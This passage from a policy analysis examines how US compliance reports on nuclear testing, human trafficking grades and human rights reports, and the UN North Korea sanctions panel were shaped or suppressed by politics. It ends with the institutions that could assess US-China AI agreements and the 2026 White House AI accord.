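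A government can also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, a method called decoupling. The shock wave weakens as it crosses the empty space, so less of its energy enters the rock. The effect is usually written as a factor D:

apparent yield = true yield / D.

The highest recorded value of D is 70, for a test in salt, according to a 2012 US National Academies study cited by Liang. The study expected values of 20 to 40 in hard rock. Kitov gives 5 to 10 for tunnel-shaped cavities. With D at 30, a 300-tonne explosion would look like a 10-tonne one.

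Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton test by decoupling requires a cavity about 20 metres in radius, which means removing some 33,500 cubic metres of rock. Vaporised material may also escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test.

### The wording from 2010 to 2025

Ford traces the public wording up to 2020. The later entries in the table are based on the 2025 edition and on outside accounts of the reports in between.

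| Edition | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | No sign of activity inconsistent with its declared moratorium | The same |
| 2014 to 2016 | Moratoria mentioned, nothing on adherence | The same |
| 2017 and 2018 | The same, with a pointer to classified reporting | The same |
| August 2019 | Has conducted tests that created nuclear yield | Concerns; "probably" carried out tests or experiments related to nuclear weapons in 2018 |
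| 2020 | Experiments created yield and did not meet the US zero-yield standard | Concerns about the zero-yield standard |
| 2021 to 2024 | Finding repeated | Concerns repeated |
| 2025 | Earlier finding recalled, no new issues | Still "concerned", no new issues |

The first and fourth rows could both be true, though they seem to contradict each other because the 2019 accusation covered 1995 to 2018. In 2010 officials measured each state against its own declared moratorium, and only for that report's period. In 2020 they measured Russia against the American standard, and Russia may never have accepted that its moratorium ruled out very small yields. Even if both findings are true, a reader of the 2010 report would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

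From 2014 to 2018, officials mentioned the testing moratoria in the public report without saying whether any country was observing them. In 2017 and 2018 they added that "additional country information" was available in more highly classified reporting. Cleared members of Congress therefore knew where to look, but the public could not tell which country the note concerned. The accusation against Russia entered the public report only after the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had made it publicly. Because the silence continued under both the Obama and Trump administrations, secrecy or doubt explains it better than a wish to protect Moscow.

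In 2020, U.S. officials admitted that they did not know how many supercritical experiments, "if any", Russia had conducted in 2019. They have published no evidence for their finding on Russia. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* shows that the first compliance report under Joe Biden, in 2021, repeated the finding in the same words.

Officials never made as strong a claim about China. The phrase "tests or experiments" could include subcritical work, which the standard allows. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, officials also complained in the 2020 report that China had blocked the test-ban organisation's access to its seismic sensors. Some journalists took that year's summary to mean that China had tested, and Loftis had to explain that officials had not concluded this. A later assessment, described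 in Kurdistan24's *U.S. Alleges China Conducted Secret Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Pact Expires*, expressed concern about China's lack of transparency and continued work at its Lop Nur test site in 2020, but did not mention a test in June 2020.

In 2025, the U.S. Department of State obscured the difference between its findings on Russia and China. Officials recalled in the section on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty that earlier reports had found supercritical Russian tests, but in the section on the moratoria they said only that they remained "concerned" about both countries. They also wrote that they had identified no new issues "for the unclassified Compliance Report", which leaves open what the classified annexes contained.

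### The accusation of February 2026

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He gave a date for only one test, 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to hide its tests because it knew they broke its commitments. The American delegation had the speech circulated as an official conference document (DiNanno, 2026).

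DiNanno offered no evidence that day. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) cites a former senior official who said the information had been declassified. DiNanno cited the annual compliance report when he accused Russia in the same speech, but he could not cite it against China because no public edition had found that China had tested.

Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw, whose bureau took over the compliance report, gave details of the alleged Chinese test on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. A station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He called it a nuclear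 test, but would not estimate its size or say whether the United States had evidence besides the seismic readings.

Six days later in Geneva, he more cautiously called the event "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*. He said the signals suggested a single blast, which was not typical of mining. He also complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows them to its own test site in Nevada.

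A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the charge "completely groundless" on 11 February and accused Washington of inventing pretexts for its own tests. China's ambassador in Geneva repeated the accusation after Yeaw spoke and said China had always kept its commitment to suspend testing.

### What independent analysts found

On 6 February, the test-ban organisation first said that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day in question. After Yeaw gave the time, it reported two very small events 12 seconds apart. The two statements are compatible, because both events were far below the level at which the network can identify an explosion. The organisation said that its data alone could not establish the cause with confidence. Yeaw described only one blast. The organisation's coordinates put the two events almost 60 kilometres apart, though location estimates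 for such weak events are rough.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, also found a signal at 9:18 from the Lop Nur region. Explosions push outwards on the surrounding rock and produce strong compression waves, while earthquakes usually produce relatively more sideways (shear) motion. This signal had strong compression waves, but NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test.

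Ben Dando, who leads this work at NORSAR, told Brumfiel that the magnitude would correspond to perhaps tens of tons of TNT without muffling, and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with it. The uncertainty is much greater than in the 1980s dispute over Soviet yields. An apparent yield of 20 tonnes would mean a true yield of 20 tonnes without a cavity, 100 to 200 tonnes in a tunnel, and 400 to 800 tonnes in a well-made cavity in hard rock.

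The National Academies thought that tests with yields below 100 tons would help mainly with safety and simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a country improve its weapon designs.

Other searches were also inconclusive. Kitov applied cross-correlation to three days of data around 22 June without knowing the alleged time of the test. He found 30 candidate events in the region, 12 of them on 22 June, but no analyst had yet reviewed them. Twenty fell between 6:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time, which suggested to him that most came from mines and other industry. The alleged time of the test is also within those hours. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one tunnel area at Lop Nur from March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change, but the site is large and a test there might not have left visible traces.

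Even if the event was an explosion, seismic waves do not show whether it was nuclear or chemical. Yeaw's argument that it was not a mine blast is reasonable, because mine operators usually fire charges in sequence, but it does not rule out a single chemical blast in a tunnel. The United States sets off such blasts. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes one designed to help Americans recognise muffled nuclear tests.

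### A withheld finding or a convenient one

To show that officials played down the event, we would need to know when American analysts decided it was a nuclear test. No official has said when, as TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* noted after DiNanno's speech. Officials had to declassify something, so they had held information back, but it could equally have been a firm finding or an unexplained signal.

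A political motive that lasted the whole five years is also hard to find. Trump remained president for seven months after the event, and his administration had already hinted at new American tests, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A Chinese explosion would have helped it make the case. His second administration's April 2025 report did not mention an explosion either. Biden's officials may have had more reason to keep quiet, but they were in office for only part of the period. Doubt about the evidence, or a wish to protect it, fits the whole period better.

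New analysis could explain the delay. Rodgers and Bermudez note that the US government carried out experiments with conventional explosives from 2021 to 2023 to learn what muffled nuclear tests look like. They suggest that the results may have helped analysts reinterpret the 2020 data.

The suspicion that the accusation against China is a pretext for U.S. testing rests partly on timing. On 30 October 2025 Trump said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno mentioned this announcement immediately before accusing China. According to RFE/RL, Yeaw linked the two more directly, saying that the United States would not keep to strict zero yield if others did not. *U.S. offers more details on claim China conducted secret nuclear weapons test* (Taylor and Cadell, 2026) called the contested claim a catalyst for Trump's push to test. Trump's energy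 secretary, however, had said that the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions.

The accusation could be true even though it was useful, and NORSAR's work shows that the officials did not invent the signal. But they stated as fact that the event was nuclear and supercritical, which the published data cannot show. Under the compliance report's definitions, the public evidence supports an adherence concern but not a finding. Overstatement is therefore the better supported of the two charges, unless the United States has further intelligence that Yeaw would not discuss.

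Nobody outside the government can tell whether the intelligence agencies are as sure of the charge as DiNanno was. A 2026 compliance report might have helped to answer that, but none is public. The charge rests on speeches and briefings, and the reporting law does not require the director of national intelligence to agree to those. In a report, officials would have had to choose between a finding and a concern, and to give Congress a summary of the agencies' conclusions. Daryl Kimball said in *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), his remarks for a UN briefing in October 2026, that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations against either country.

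### What a public report could have settled

If analysts had noticed the signal by April 2021, that month's report could have given its date, time and magnitude in one sentence, and outsiders could have examined it almost five years earlier. Publishing those details would not have exposed a secret sensor, because the signal came from a station in the international network, but it would have shown China how closely Americans were studying small events.

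The events of February 2026 show how much knowing the exact time of a suspected explosion helps in finding its seismic signal. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, searched public seismic data when he knew only the date and found no sign of an explosion near the test site, according to NPR (2026). Two days after Yeaw gave the time, NORSAR announced that it had found the signal.

Officials could also have stated separately how confident they were that the event was an explosion, that it was nuclear and that it was supercritical. DiNanno and Yeaw combined these judgements, but the seismic evidence is relevant only to whether the event was an explosion.

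Seismic data alone could not have proved that the explosion was nuclear. Proof would require radioactive traces, secret intelligence or access to the site. The test-ban treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. Samples from Lop Nur might still settle the question, because a nuclear explosion leaves radioactive material in the rock for decades, but China would have to let visitors collect them in the right tunnel.

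*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, October 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. If China agrees, Yeaw's bureau will have a reason to soften its accusation in the next compliance report, since a formal finding could put the visits at risk.

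## Evidence from trafficking reports, human rights reports and a UN sanctions panel

Arms control has produced only a handful of disputed findings, and governments keep much of the evidence for them secret. The State Department also reports to Congress every year on how nearly 200 governments fight human trafficking and respect human rights. Victims, lawyers and campaigners can publicly describe much of what those governments do. Journalists have therefore been able to count how often diplomats overruled specialists, and scholars have measured which countries the department favoured.

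### The trafficking office and its superiors

A 2000 law created the Office to Monitor and Combat Trafficking in Persons and its annual report, and set standards for grading other governments, according to the Heritage Foundation's *A Call to Review Evaluation Methods in the Trafficking in Persons Report*. Tier 1 governments meet the American minimum standards. Tier 2 governments fall short but are making significant efforts, and the State Department puts those that need special scrutiny on a Tier 2 Watch List. Tier 3 governments fall short and are not making significant efforts. A Tier 3 grade can limit a country's access to aid, but the United States frequently waives the penalty.

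Like the verification bureau, the State Department's trafficking office has a legal mandate but cannot publish a judgement that senior officials reject. In August 2015 Reuters reported, based on interviews with more than a dozen people in Washington and abroad, that the office had disagreed with the department's diplomatic bureaus over the grades of 17 of the 188 countries and territories in that year's report. The office won three of these disputes, its worst result in 15 years. In a typical year it won more than half.

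| Country | What the office wanted | Published grade | American interest at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Keep on Tier 3 | Tier 2 Watch List | A Pacific trade agreement |
| Cuba | Keep on Tier 3 | Tier 2 Watch List | Restored diplomatic relations |
| China | Lower to Tier 3 | Tier 2 Watch List | Relations with the second-largest economy |
| Mexico | A grade below Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Trade, and help against drugs and illegal migration |

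The office's most prominent success was Thailand, which stayed on Tier 3 although diplomats wanted to upgrade it.

The specialists had a strong case for keeping Malaysia on Tier 3, since convictions for trafficking there had fallen from nine in 2013 to three in 2014. But in June 2015 Congress gave Barack Obama wider powers to negotiate trade agreements and barred agreements with Tier 3 countries. A Tier 3 grade would have endangered the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which Malaysia was due to join. Congress meant to penalise trafficking, but the ban also gave the administration a strong reason to raise Malaysia's grade. After Reuters revealed the planned upgrade on 8 July, 160 representatives and 18 senators urged Secretary of State John Kerry to keep Malaysia on Tier 3. The department published the upgrade on 27 July.

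The department's spokesman, John Kirby, denied that politics had decided the grades. He said officials reached final decisions "only after rigorous analysis and discussion" among the office, the regional bureaus and senior leaders. Sarah Sewall, the under secretary who oversaw the office, answered "No, no, no" when reporters asked whether trade explained Malaysia's upgrade. But Mark Lagon, who had run the office under George W. Bush, told The Washington Diplomat that upgrading Cuba and particularly Malaysia on their merits was "far-fetched".

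The count comes from unnamed people, some of whom probably sympathised with the office, but Kirby described the procedure without offering a different count. The 14 countries were about 7 per cent of those in the report, so the specialists' grades apparently stood for most countries. The specialists lost mainly on countries where the United States had important interests, including China, India and Mexico. A high overall rate of agreement would therefore be a poor test of whether a specialist office is independent.

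Some diplomats told Reuters privately that the specialists should not behave like "purists", because the United States also needed to keep talking to authoritarian governments and to make trade agreements that could lift people out of poverty. These are reasons to waive a penalty, which the law allows, but they have no bearing on whether Malaysia was making significant efforts.

Senior officials changed the grades but left much of the criticism in the text. They kept China off Tier 3 although the published report found no increase in its efforts. They upgraded Cuba although it criticised the country's handling of alleged forced labour in medical missions abroad. Readers could see that the grades did not fit the evidence. Readers of an arms control compliance report would find this comparison harder, because the law lets officials put the summary of the intelligence agencies' conclusions in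 a classified annex.

The office's influence changed over the years, though its basic legal mandate stayed much the same. At first, the heads of the regional bureaus met with the specialists and had an almost equal say in the grades. John Miller, a former congressman who led the office from 2002 to 2006, ended this practice. By 2004 his office decided the grades, and diplomats who objected had to appeal to the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, who according to Miller "rarely overruled me". In 2015 the office had been without a confirmed head since the previous November, and Sewall presented its recommendations at meetings with some of the department's most powerful diplomats, including the deputy secretary and Kerry's chief of staff.

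Miller was describing his own success, and Armitage did not comment. Still, the rule requiring diplomats to appeal probably helped, because it made them defend each change to someone senior. A similar rule for compliance findings would let the verification staff's draft stand unless a named official overruled it. The 1999 law gives their chief a seat at interagency meetings but does not let the staff's draft stand by default.

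### What the grades changed abroad

Politics affected the grades, but governments still responded to them. According to Reuters, the report helped press Switzerland to close loopholes that had allowed the prostitution of minors, and helped press the Dominican Republic to convict more traffickers. These examples may not be typical, so the political scientists Judith Kelley of Duke University and Beth Simmons of Harvard looked for a general pattern.

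Kelley and Simmons, in *Politics by Number*, examined when countries made human trafficking a crime. The State Department's trafficking report covered far fewer countries in its early years, so they could compare countries inside and outside it. Countries were more likely to pass such laws once the report included them. An earlier working paper, *From Scrutiny to Shame* (2012), found that governments responded faster to harsher grades and reacted when their grade first dropped below a threshold. The result held after controlling for American aid and sanctions. Aid strengthened the effect of a bad grade, but scrutiny and shame each had an effect without it.

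This is good evidence that publicity matters, though the department did not choose countries at random. It may have added a country just as campaigners there were becoming active, and they might have won a new law anyway. Passing a law is also easier than enforcing it. In *Scorecard Diplomacy*, Kelley therefore added a global survey of non-governmental organisations, thousands of diplomatic cables and 90 interviews to trace how the grades affected officials. She wrote on the political science site Good Authority that the grade is only part of the pressure. American diplomats negotiate with governments throughout the year, and local journalists and campaigners use the report to press for change. She thought that even scorecards that were biased or rested on doubtful assumptions influenced governments.

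If Kelley is right, one distorted report need not make the reporting as a whole useless. Mark Taylor, who had coordinated the trafficking report, was more pessimistic, telling Reuters that a single year of such political interference could "kill its credibility". Kelley's articles with Simmons predate the 2015 dispute, so they cannot show which view is right. China lost its better grade in 2017, when the department lowered it to Tier 3, according to an article reposted by Almendron (2017). However, this may have reflected a wish to rebuke Beijing as much as a belated acceptance of the specialists' view.

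Publicity can probably do less for arms control than its effect on trafficking laws suggests. A government gives up little when it makes trafficking a crime, and many of its own citizens may want the law. Russia would have had to give up a missile it had spent years developing, and a public finding did not persuade it to.

When governments care about their grades, the officials who write the report also come under pressure. Many countries lobby American embassies to stay off Tier 3, and the embassies and regional bureaus then argue for them in Washington. The report's writers therefore need more protection within their own government as the report becomes more effective abroad.

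The protection weakened in 2025. According to a Guardian investigation summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), the department cut the office's staff by more than 70 per cent and withheld that year's report after officials had finished it. A spokesperson told NOTUS that it was "false to assume that more staff equates to better results" and that the office could still meet its legal duties. The report had been largely on time over the previous decade. In 2025 the department put it online at the end of September, three months after the legal deadline, following what The Guardian described as bipartisan pressure from Congress.

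The 2025 edition also drew suspicions of overstatement. Officials warned that South Africa and Brazil could face sanctions if they did not do more, and Freedom Collaborative's *The delayed U.S. TIP Report names Cambodia as a state sponsor* noted that Donald Trump was quarrelling with both governments over other matters. These disputes are a reason to check the findings, but they don't show that either country's record is good.

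Outsiders can make such checks because many of the facts are public. In the next edition, the department lowered Hong Kong to Tier 3, according to CNA's *Hong Kong rejects US downgrade to lowest tier in human trafficking report* (2026). The authorities there had investigated 11 cases in 2025, prosecuted one suspect and convicted two traffickers. Hong Kong's government called the grade "entirely unfounded" but confirmed the report's figures for screenings and victims. The two sides disagreed mainly about what the facts implied, whereas the United States and Russia disagreed even about the range of the Russian missile.

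### Comparing human rights reports with Amnesty International's

The State Department's human rights reports began in the 1970s, when Congress wanted to tie foreign aid more closely to human rights. A 1979 amendment extended them to every member of the United Nations, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). Embassy staff, who have to work with the government they are describing, write the first drafts, and the department's human rights bureau leads the editing in Washington.

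The reports don't rank countries, so researchers have to turn the prose into numbers. Many use the Political Terror Scale, for which coders read each State Department report and the matching report by Amnesty International, a human rights organisation based in London. They score each on a five-point scale, where a higher score means worse repression. The simplest measure of favouritism is the difference between the two:

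gap = State Department score − Amnesty score.

A negative gap means that the department described a government more gently than Amnesty did. This does not prove bias, because Amnesty may be too harsh or have better sources in some countries. Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott (2009), in *The Strategic Determinants of U.S. Human Rights Reporting*, dealt with this problem by comparing changes in the gap. They looked at America's Cold War allies and at other countries, before and after the Cold War ended:

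favouritism = (allies' gap during − allies' gap after) − (others' gap during − others' gap after).

Suppose, as an invented example, that the allies' average gap moved from −0.6 to −0.2 and the other countries' average gap from −0.3 to −0.2. Subtracting the later gap from the earlier one gives −0.4 for allies and −0.1 for other countries, so the estimated favour to allies is −0.3 points. Any strictness by Amnesty that stayed constant cancels out.

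Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott found that being a US ally during the Cold War significantly improved a country's treatment in the State Department's human rights reports relative to Amnesty's. This method would mislead if Amnesty had changed how it treated American allies at the same time. Their later study, *Government Distortion in Independently Owned Media* (2010), offers a check. Most members of the UN Security Council hold their seats for only two years, and a friendly government is especially valuable to Washington while it has a vote there. The economists measured friendliness by how often a country had voted with the United States and against the Soviet Union in the General Assembly. They compared countries on and off the Council, controlling for permanent differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in a given year.

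The State Department reported fewer abuses by close allies when they joined the Council. Amnesty's reports showed no such pattern, and neither did many measures of countries' political institutions, so real improvements by allied governments are unlikely to explain the drop. This is stronger evidence of muting than any single arms control case, because it does not depend on guessing what one official was thinking.

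Newspapers did not correct the distortion. The economists estimated that joining the Council led to about 40 per cent fewer articles on abuses in a fairly close American ally than in a country that seldom voted with Washington. They attributed this to government pressure on the press, and also cited internal memos from the Reagan years as evidence of that pressure. The effect on coverage disappeared after the Cold War.

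The department's own human rights reports also improved. GAO's *Human Rights* (1990) found that the department less often understated abuses to protect allied and friendly countries, and that it had set a standard format for the reports. Human Rights Watch (2002) found the reports largely candid, even about Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan, but said the one on Colombia seemed to overstate the army's progress in cutting its ties with paramilitary groups. Congress had made aid to Colombia conditional on human rights, and the department was preparing to certify that the country had met the conditions. As with Malaysia's trafficking grade, the apparent distortion occurred where a law tied a benefit to the finding.

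Steven Poe, Sabine Carey and Tanya Vazquez concluded in 2001 that the department still treated allies and trading partners more gently than rivals after the Cold War. Foreign governments could also influence the text through lobbyists. Jon Pevehouse and Felicity Vabulas, in an article summarised by PoliSciData, compared the reports from 1976 to 2012 with the lobbying contracts that foreign governments must disclose. Governments that lobbied more received better reports, compared with both Amnesty's reports and the department's own report from the year before. Pevehouse and Vabulas estimated that more lobbying raised the chance of a favourable report by as much as 25 per cent. Some of this link could reflect real reform, because a government that expects to improve may also hire more lobbyists to publicise the improvement.

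### The shortened reports of 2025

In August 2025 the department released its reports on human rights in 2024, about six months later than usual. Axios' *State Department releases scaled-back human rights reports* (2025) found them far shorter than the previous year's, with strikingly different language on the administration's allies. The department said it had "streamlined" them to make them more useful and closer to what the law required. According to the New Lines Institute, National Public Radio had obtained memos that removed whole categories of abuse during drafting. The National Immigration Project's *Comparison Charts of 2023 and 2024 Department of State Human Rights Reports* (2026) lists harsh prison conditions and government corruption among the subjects officials intended to drop.

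Officials may have had innocent reasons for shortening reports that had grown very long, but those reasons do not easily explain the treatment of El Salvador. Officials wrote that there were "no credible reports of significant human rights abuses" there (The Intercept, 2025), although Amnesty and others had documented torture and mass arbitrary detention. They also wrote that the situation had not changed significantly during the year, but Human Rights First pointed out that the department's previous report had listed a wide range of serious abuses. If conditions had not changed, one of the two reports was wrong. Human Rights First found the same contradiction in the report on Hungary. Both governments were friendly with the Trump administration.

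A former official writing for the Council on Foreign Relations judged the new reports more favourably. He thought they were still generally honest, even about American allies, and that earlier administrations had also favoured some subjects and written too much about Israel. He may be right about most countries, but, as with the trafficking grades, the average is weak evidence about the few countries where the administration most wanted a particular answer.

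The human rights reporting law did not prevent the cuts. It requires a "full and complete report" on internationally recognised human rights but lets officials decide much of the detail, and the department even cited its legal mandate as a reason for writing less. The arms control law is stricter because officials must keep discussing a significant question until it is resolved. A similar clause in the human rights law would have required officials to explain what had become of El Salvador's earlier abuses.

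More changes may follow. In November 2025 the department told its staff to concentrate on "natural rights", according to Amnesty International USA's *With Latest Reported Overhaul of Human Rights Reports, Trump Administration Doubles Down* (2025). A new framework makes it harder to compare one year's report with the next, even where the facts have not changed.

Researchers could measure favouritism in these reports only because Amnesty described the same countries every year. For most arms control subjects, there is no comparable second source. Norwegian seismologists can check a claim about a nuclear test, but no private organisation records the flights of Russian cruise missiles. In 2019 the House committee chairmen used a classified annex as their second source on Iran. Only readers with clearances can make that kind of comparison, and it works only if the annex is fuller than the public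 text.

### A UN panel that Russia could end

Both State Department reports are written by people who work for one government and answer to its political leaders. The UN Security Council tried a different arrangement after North Korea's second nuclear test in May 2009, when it created a panel of experts to investigate breaches of its sanctions on the country. The panel eventually had eight members, including a Russian and a Chinese expert, who were supposed to use their own judgement rather than follow their governments' instructions.

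The experts reported twice a year. *Russia Just Gutted the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, credited their findings with "near universal trust". The panel's mixed membership probably explains much of this trust. A government could dismiss an American accusation more easily than one that a Russian and a Chinese expert had helped to write.

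The same membership allowed governments to put pressure on the panel over what its reports said. In September 2018 the American ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, accused Russia of making the panel change a report that had described Russian violations. FDD's *Russian Veto Kills UN Body Monitoring North Korea Sanctions* (2024), from a hawkish Washington research group, accused Russia and China of obstructing the panel's reporting for years. Haley and FDD were both hostile to Moscow, but Russia had an obvious interest in what the panel reported.

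In early 2024 the experts said they were investigating reports of arms transfers between North Korea and Russia, which was at war in Ukraine. Weeks later, on 28 March, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate (Bottollier-Depois, 2024, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions*). Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted for renewal and China abstained. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that sanctions had become "irrelevant" to North Korea's nuclear programme and that Western states wanted to "strangle" the country (AP, 2024). But sanctions had already been failing to stop the programme for years, and Russia had repeatedly agreed to renew the mandate before, so the new investigation explains the timing better than Nebenzia's argument does.

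Russia's veto ended the panel's mandate but not the sanctions. The sanctions had no expiry date, so lifting them would have required a new resolution, which the United States could have vetoed. The panel's mandate had to be renewed each year, so any permanent member could end it by vetoing the renewal. If the Council had created the panel without an expiry date, Russia would have needed American consent to abolish it. The American compliance report has this kind of protection, since the duty to produce it continues until Congress repeals it.

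### Eleven governments in place of the panel

The United States immediately began looking for a substitute for the panel, according to *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024). In October 2024 it set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team with South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and five European states. The team published its first report in May 2025, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, which the panel had been investigating when Russia ended it. A second report, in October 2025, covered North Korean hackers and computer workers abroad.

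Russia cannot veto the team's work or argue over its drafts. But all 11 governments are American allies or close partners, and neither Russia nor China has any part in the findings. RUSI predicted after the veto that many countries would suspect Western reports of being propaganda for Western intelligence agencies, even when the evidence was clear. Nobody seems to have measured whether the team's reports persuade governments outside the group.

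Having 11 governments on the team makes it harder for any one of them to suppress a finding for its own diplomatic reasons, because the other ten have seen the evidence and can publish it. The team offers less protection against overstatement, because its members have similar views of North Korea and Russia, and none has much reason to argue for the accused.

Secret evidence makes it even harder to choose who should write the reports. The UN panel had no satellites or spies, so it relied on information from governments, public records, commercial images and its own inquiries. Outside authors can stop a government from rewording a finding, but they cannot report evidence that the government never gives them. This limit matters less for smuggling by sea, where private researchers can find a good deal of evidence themselves. RUSI analysts, for example, had just published evidence of North Korean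 tankers loading oil in Russian ports.

Assessing a cruise missile's range is different, because governments hold nearly all the useful data. The United States would be very unlikely to give its best intelligence on a Russian weapon to a panel with a Russian member. It could share more with a team of allies, but Russia and governments sympathetic to it would have little reason to accept the team's findings.

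## Whether AI agreements need comparable institutions

Officials can only judge compliance against an obligation, and governments have accepted few on AI. The United States signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI when it opened for signature in September 2024, but China took no part in negotiating it. The convention is written as a binding treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, leaves national defence out of its scope, and lets parties exempt work that protects their national security. Each party reports on its own measures to a conference of the parties. The convention does not limit how powerful a system a state may train, so officials writing an arms control report would find little in it to assess.

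### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The best-known commitments between the two leading AI powers are political. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington, where he and Donald Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) carried the Chinese account). The two governments described the outcome similarly, but the White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI".

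Two months later, the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported that the talks had "yet to produce much in the way of tangible results". The incident channel was still a proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned to discuss with Vice Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen in mid-November, along with safety protocols and testing standards.

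Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced an agreement on military AI the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that he described the commitment in at least two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. A drone choosing a target would be covered by the first version but might not be by the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

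A compliance finding would depend on which version the two leaders accepted. Verifying compliance would be a harder problem, even with a clearer text, because a satellite can photograph a drone but cannot show whether an officer approved its attack. American analysts had the same difficulty with the Soviet SA-5 radar and the Russian cruise missile.

The incident channel is also undefined. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would need domestic rules obliging companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

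### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a two-page voluntary commitment by American companies and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised four layers of oversight: controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

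The AI accord promises an outside auditor, which goes further than the American compliance report, which no outsider writes or checks. But the auditors report to the board committee, according to the four commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). None of the four requires a company to show the auditor's conclusions to the government, Congress or the public. The accord also doesn't set up a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

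An auditor in that position has some of the weaknesses of the State Department's verification bureau. The auditor may reach an honest conclusion that is seen only by people with a reason to keep it quiet. The board committee is supposed to be independent of management, but its members have a duty to the company, and an unfavorable audit could delay a product or lower the share price.

### Who promotes, negotiates and assesses

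The verification bureau was meant to separate judging compliance with a treaty from negotiating it. With AI, the US government also has a third job, promoting American companies, which it openly wants to win. Several departments share these jobs, and some do more than one.

The Treasury has led the recent talks with China. The Commerce Department promotes American exports, controls the export of advanced chips and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that found that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The finding may well be right, but the department that produced it also has an interest in foreign customers choosing American products.

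In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. In his announcement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026), he tasked it with keeping America ahead in AI and protecting the interests of all Americans. It has 120 days to report to him on subjects including AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacked a durable strategy with congressional authorisation. Her concern about durability was reasonable, because a president can disband a task force he created.

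The force's chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. If the compliance report ever covered an AI agreement, Clayton would have to concur in its findings, and he would write the substitute if the report was late. He would therefore be checking the State Department's wording while also being responsible for American leadership in AI. That might make him accept evidence against a Chinese company more readily than evidence against an American one. His appointment also has an advantage, because he can bring secret intelligence into AI policy. US intelligence agencies had been seeking a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

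If the Treasury kept charge of the negotiations, the State Department officials who draft the compliance report would be judging another department's agreement. That would give them more separation from the negotiators than they have had in arms control since 2010. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio is also Trump's national security adviser, and in that role he coordinates the policy that a finding of a violation might disrupt.

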